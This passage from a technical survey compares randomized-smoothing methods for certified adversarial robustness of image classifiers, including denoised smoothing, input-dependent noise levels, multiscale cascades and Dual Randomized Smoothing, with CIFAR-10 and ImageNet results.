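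The last row shows a real improvement at larger radii. All its figures come from one noise level, which must be at least 0.5, because 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80. At σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' network had 66% clean accuracy and 22% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a classifier of the same design and get 75.2% and 46.6%. Some of this gain may come from luck or a difference in set-up. They tested 500 pictures, and their own run of ordinary fine-tuning reached 42.8% at radius 1.0, six points more than Carlini and colleagues got with a larger classifier. But their method beat their own fine-tuning run by about four points.

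### Higher figures that don't hold up

*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) omits the denoiser and instead adapts a pretrained transformer to noise by training a small number of added parameters, as few as 81,000. The paper reports certified accuracies of 94.6% to 98.2% on CIFAR-10, far above everything else here, but these figures aren't comparable with the others. Its table sorts its own results by noise level and the competing results by radius, under the same headings. Several of the certified accuracies are also higher than the same model's clean accuracy, which is impossible if both refer to the same test.

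Even as clean accuracies, the figures are surprisingly high. Jeong and Shin's pretrained transformer, trained on noise at σ = 1.0, classified 42.2% of pictures correctly, while Fu and Wang report over 90%. This may be because Fu and Wang added the noise after enlarging the pictures to the transformer's input size of 224 × 224. Averaging over the enlarged pixels would then remove most of the noise, and the certificate would apply to changes in the enlarged picture, where any change to the original is about seven times as long.

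The 2026 results described earlier don't surpass one-step denoising with a fine-tuned classifier either. HyCAS, from Dhar and colleagues, has lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at radius 0.5 than the fine-tuned residual network from 2022. The higher numbers in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* are not valid certificates.

Hu and colleagues, who build Lipschitz networks, make two objections that apply to every method in this section. The first is that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for critical security uses, and that lowering it would take many more votes. But the same number of votes can give a far smaller chance while lowering the sampling ceiling only slightly. Their second objection, that these methods need too much computation, is stronger. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second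 on a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 votes take two minutes per picture, and the full test set takes two weeks.

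## Choosing the noise level for each input

Every method described so far uses one noise level σ for all pictures, although the best level varies widely from picture to picture. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) searched for the σ that gives each picture the largest certified radius. It was 0.37 for one photograph, instead of the fixed 0.5, and 0.42 for another, instead of the fixed 0.25. Jeong and Shin raised the noise on CIFAR-10 pictures until the correct class lost its majority. They found that ships can be classified correctly with much more noise than most classes, possibly because of the sea around them.

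A fixed σ is too low for some pictures and too high for others. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, a picture of a ship cannot get a certified radius above 0.95, even if the classifier would still label nearly all the copies as a ship at σ = 1.0. A picture of a cat that is easy to classify at σ = 0.25 may have no majority label at σ = 1.0. A classifier that chose σ for each picture could in principle combine high clean accuracy with large radii, but an attacker can try to influence the choice of σ.

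### How an attacker can exploit the choice

A system that collects votes at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 and returns the answer with the larger radius would have the same weakness as HyCAS. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can shrink that radius until the other vote has a larger one for a different answer.

The Gaussian theorem does not apply here because it assumes the same σ at x and x + δ. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed that without this assumption, one of the worst classifier's two regions is a ball instead of a half-space, which matters greatly in high dimensions.

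On CIFAR-10, the length of a noise vector varies very little: it is about 13.9 at σ = 0.25 and about 13.0 at σ = 0.235. A base classifier could return "bird" for inputs within 13.3 of the picture and "frog" for inputs further out. "Frog" would then get 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25, but lowering σ by 6% to 0.235 would give "bird" about 95% of the votes for the same picture.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that if p_A is 0.999 on CIFAR-10, the votes at x cannot certify any altered image whose σ is below 95.3% of the σ at x. For ImageNet, the limit is 99.4%. Certifying a useful radius requires the two σ values to be even closer, because these limits already apply at distance zero.

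They then built a classifier that respects the limits. Its noise level satisfies

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖

and the certificate assumes that the attacker can reach the highest and lowest σ this allows at each distance. The noise increases with a picture's average distance from its 20 nearest training pictures, on the theory that isolated pictures tend to be far from a class boundary. With r = 0.01, two CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 16 can differ in σ by at most 17%.

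Varying the noise level this slightly had little effect. At σ ≈ 0.25, clean accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for constant noise, and the difference was not statistically significant. The accuracy gap between classes did not shrink either. The main benefit was that the certified accuracy curve ended less abruptly, because some images received more noise than the base level.

### Remembering earlier answers

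Alfarra and colleagues let σ vary freely and use gradient ascent to find the level with the largest certified radius at each picture. Using this only at test time, on networks trained in the ordinary way, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.1% to 47.8% at radius 0.5, while clean accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.2%. Choosing σ per picture in training as well gave 50.4% and 79.8%. (Each figure is the best over several networks for that radius.)

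Their first version applied the usual certificate to each picture, which is invalid for the reason above. A later version adds a memory of every picture the system has classified, with its answer and certified region. When a new picture arrives, there are three cases:

- If its region overlaps only stored regions with the same answer, the system stores it unchanged.
- If the picture lies inside a stored region with a different answer, the system returns the stored answer and trims the new region to fit inside the old one.
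- If the picture lies outside such a region but its own region overlaps it, the system keeps the new answer and trims the new region until the overlap is gone.

Nearby pictures can then never have conflicting certificates, but the answers depend on the order of the queries. If the system receives the original picture of a frog first, it stores "frog" and gives the same answer for every altered copy within the radius. If it first receives an altered copy and classifies it as "bird", it may store a region that contains the original, which it will then also classify as "bird". In a real attack, the system usually receives only the altered copy. The certified accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues report therefore depends on the system having already classified the clean picture.

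No conflicts between stored regions occurred in the experiments. This is unsurprising, because most test images are much further apart than the certified radii, and the experiments did not include attackers who send altered copies first.

In 2021, Wang, Zhai and others proposed a similar scheme that divides the input space into balls and keeps σ constant within each. It also creates and stores its regions at test time. Sun and colleagues point out that the system therefore can't classify pictures in parallel, and that its answers depend on earlier ones.

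### Adapting to a noisy copy

A system can avoid the need for a memory by looking only at a noisy copy of the picture when it decides how to proceed. The noise then limits the attacker's influence on the decision. Lyu and colleagues prove that a classifier can use several noisy copies in sequence, with each step depending on the results of the earlier ones, and still have the same certified radius as ordinary smoothing with a noise level given by

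1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

For example, two steps with σ = 0.354 affect the certified guarantee as much as one step with σ = 0.25. This makes sense because averaging two copies of the same picture, each with noise at σ = 0.354, reduces the noise to σ = 0.25.

Their classifier for ℓ∞ attacks uses the first noisy copy of the picture to compute a mask, which gives less weight to the parts that don't matter. The second step applies the mask to the picture and adds new noise to it. Suppose the mask keeps a quarter of the colour values and sets the rest to zero. Masking then halves the ℓ2 length of a change of ε to every colour value, so the second step needs only half the noise.

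This does not help against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into the part that the mask keeps. The method also uses the same total noise budget for every picture, so it does not give ships more noise than cats.

### The multiscale cascade

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, by Jeong and Shin, tries several fixed noise levels in order, starting with the highest. If a class gets more than half of the votes at one level, the method returns that class. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

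An attacker can change the answer in two ways. One is to take away the winner's majority at the level σ_k where the cascade stopped. The other is to give a different class a majority at a higher level, so that the cascade stops too early. The certified radius is the smaller of the distances needed for each:

R = min( σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p), min σ′ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_c(σ′)) )

Here p is the winning class's share of the votes at σ_k, and the inner minimum runs over all higher levels σ′ and all other classes c. Suppose "frog" wins at σ = 0.25 with 83% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.24. If "bird" had 35% at σ = 1.0, an attacker would need a perturbation of size 0.39 to give it a majority at that level, so the radius would stay at 0.24. If "bird" had 45%, a perturbation of 0.13 would be enough, and the radius would fall to 0.13.

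Súkeník and colleagues' limits do not apply to the cascade, because they concern certificates based on votes at a single noise level. The cascade measures the votes at every level it uses, and the ordinary theorem bounds how much each set of votes can change.

The table gives Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results. All rows use their fine-tuned diffusion model as the denoiser, with 10,000 votes per level.

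| Noise levels | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.3% | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 53.3% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5, then 0.25 | 85.1% | 53.3% | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| 1.0 | 52.6% | 36.7% | 24.9% | 16.1% |
| 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25 | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 16.2% |

Adding a lower noise level to σ = 0.5 raises clean accuracy by ten points and leaves certified accuracy practically unchanged. This is because, under the cascade's rule, a picture with a majority at the highest level keeps its answer and radius, so the lower levels can only add correct answers for pictures that would otherwise have none. Apart from sampling error, a cascade is never worse than its highest level alone.

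A cascade can perform much worse than its lowest noise level alone. At radius 0.5, the three-level cascade's certified accuracy is 21 points lower than that of σ = 0.25. One reason is that the cascade stops at the first noise level where a class wins a majority, however narrow. If the top class gets 52% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the image gets a radius of 0.05, even if that class would get 99% at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.58.

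The other reason is that a wrong majority at a high noise level is final, which makes the denoiser important. At σ = 1.0, the original diffusion model produced a wrong majority on 7.6% of pictures, compared with 23.8% for Cohen and colleagues' network, according to Súkeník and colleagues. Jeong and Shin's three-level cascade of transformers trained separately on noisy pictures had a clean accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 80.5% for the cascade with the original diffusion model. With consistency regularization, which makes votes more unanimous, the transformer cascade's clean accuracy was only 57.6%.

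If a system can accept some answers without a certificate, it can recover more accuracy by using an ordinary classifier whenever the cascade abstains. Requiring 60% of the votes at each level instead of 50% then gives 90.7% correct answers on clean pictures, with 34.5% certified at radius 0.5. Requiring 95% gives 97.8% correct answers, almost as high as the undefended classifier's 98.1%, but only 16.7% are certified. An attacker can easily change the ordinary classifier's answers.

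### Dual Randomized Smoothing

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and apply smoothing to that choice too. One smoothed classifier, the variance estimator, takes the image and returns a noise level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. A second one uses that level to classify the image.

The theorem behind it requires σ to be constant only near the picture. If σ(x) does not change within a distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ has a certified radius of R_c, then the prediction cannot change within

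R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Any altered picture within R_σ of the original gets the same σ, so the system classifies it as ordinary smoothing with that σ would. If the picture is also within R_c, ordinary smoothing gives it the same class as the original. The proof doesn't depend on the values of σ farther away.

Sun and colleagues say they avoid the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found because they use the Lipschitz proof. But their argument works with either proof of the Gaussian radius, because it doesn't require comparing votes under different noise levels. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

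CERTIFY computes both radii, and each can be wrong with a small probability. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, even if the errors are related. Sun and colleagues therefore allow each radius an error probability of 0.05%, half the usual 0.1%. This barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 in one of their examples, where σ = 1.0 and the winning class gets 99% of 100,000 votes.

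Suppose the system takes 10,000 votes at each stage for the frog picture:

1. The estimator runs on copies with σ = 1.0 and returns "0.25" for 7,000 of them. The lower bound on its share is 68.5%, so R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.685) ≈ 0.48.
2. The classifier runs on new copies with σ = 0.25 and returns "frog" for 9,700 of them. The lower bound is 96.4%, so R_c = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.964) ≈ 0.45.
3. The system returns "frog" with the smaller radius, 0.45.

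If the estimator had returned "0.25" for only 6,000 copies, R_σ would be 0.21 and the certified radius would be less than half as large, even with the same classifier votes.

The estimator always uses a σ at least as high as the highest level it can choose, so that its sampling ceiling does not limit the result. It therefore has to use the most heavily noised copies of a picture to estimate how much noise that picture tolerates.

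To train it, Sun and colleagues compute the radius R_i of each training picture at every available level and use the target probabilities

exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels give targets of 14%, 71% and 14%. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give nearly equal targets of 32%, 36% and 32%, since a wrong choice hardly matters. A consistency penalty makes the estimator's votes more unanimous, which enlarges R_σ but makes the chosen level less accurate. Rough radii from 100 votes per picture are good enough for training.

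The second stage can use a different network for each noise level, with the estimator acting as a router that sends each picture to the specialist for the chosen level. Sun and colleagues tested this with one specialist for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and better specialists gave a better combined system. An earlier system by Mueller and others also used a certified router, but only to choose between an ordinary network and a robust one. The specialists could also be Lipschitz networks, though nobody has tested that. A certified router could also fix the way HyCAS switches between its two certificates.

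### Comparison with a fixed noise level

The next table gives Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, with one-step diffusion denoising in every row and 10,000 votes at each stage.

| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 73.9% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
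| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Three-level cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 54.8% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Dual | 68.9% | 55.5% | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.3% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 71.1% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 35.4% | 25.8% | 12.2% | 6.2% |

The fine-tuned dual method beats the cascade by four to seven points at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, but its clean accuracy is more than five points lower. (In the conference version, the fine-tuned dual method's figures are slightly lower up to radius 1.25, with a clean accuracy of 70.5%, and slightly higher from radius 1.5. The relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% that Sun and colleagues give in its abstract correspond to between three and six percentage points.)

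A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method on clean images and at every radius up to 1.0, and at 1.25 it leads by 19.5% to 18.4%. Its classifier is not fine-tuned, and Carlini and colleagues found that fine-tuning adds several points of clean accuracy at this noise level. A fixed σ of 0.25 does better still up to radius 0.5, leading the dual method by more than ten points throughout, and ties with it at 0.75.

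The dual method beats σ = 0.5 only at radius 1.5 and above. At 1.5, it certifies 12.2% of pictures, compared with 11.2% for σ = 0.5, which cannot certify anything beyond 1.6 with 10,000 votes. At radius 2.0, the dual method still certifies about 6% of pictures, but it loses about two points of clean accuracy and three points of certified accuracy at radii from 0.25 to 1.0. Compared with σ = 1.0, it gains 23 points of clean accuracy with no loss at any radius in the table.

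On ImageNet, the fine-tuned dual method is not the best at any radius that Sun and colleagues list. A fixed σ of 0.5 has higher certified accuracy up to radius 1.5. At radius 1.0, for example, it certifies 52.4% of inputs and the dual method 48.0%. At radius 2.0, σ = 1.0 certifies 24.0% and the dual method 17.0%. But σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, and σ = 1.0 has only 56.0% clean accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the dual method.

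Most of the shortfall comes from choosing σ. A perfect choice for each CIFAR-10 picture would give a clean accuracy of at least 86.6%, because σ = 0.25 alone achieves that. Accuracy falls when the estimator picks a bad level, when no level gets a majority, and when R_σ is smaller than R_c. Choosing among more levels is harder, and adding σ = 0.75 as a fourth level lowered certified accuracy at every radius.

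Offering fewer noise levels helps. With only two, σ = 0.25 and 0.5, and no fine-tuning, the dual method had 78.4% clean accuracy, five points more than with a fixed σ of 0.5, but its certified accuracy fell by one point at radius 0.5 and nearly three at radius 1.0. Jeong and Shin's cascade with the same two levels gained ten points of clean accuracy over its own baseline with a fixed σ of 0.5 and lost no certified accuracy at those radii. Sun and colleagues did not include the two-level cascade in their comparison.

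Neither method adds much computation. On a consumer graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ, 20.2 with the three-level cascade and 22.6 with the dual method. If only one radius is required and it is 0.5 or less, a fixed σ = 0.25 is more accurate than either method and needs only one set of votes.
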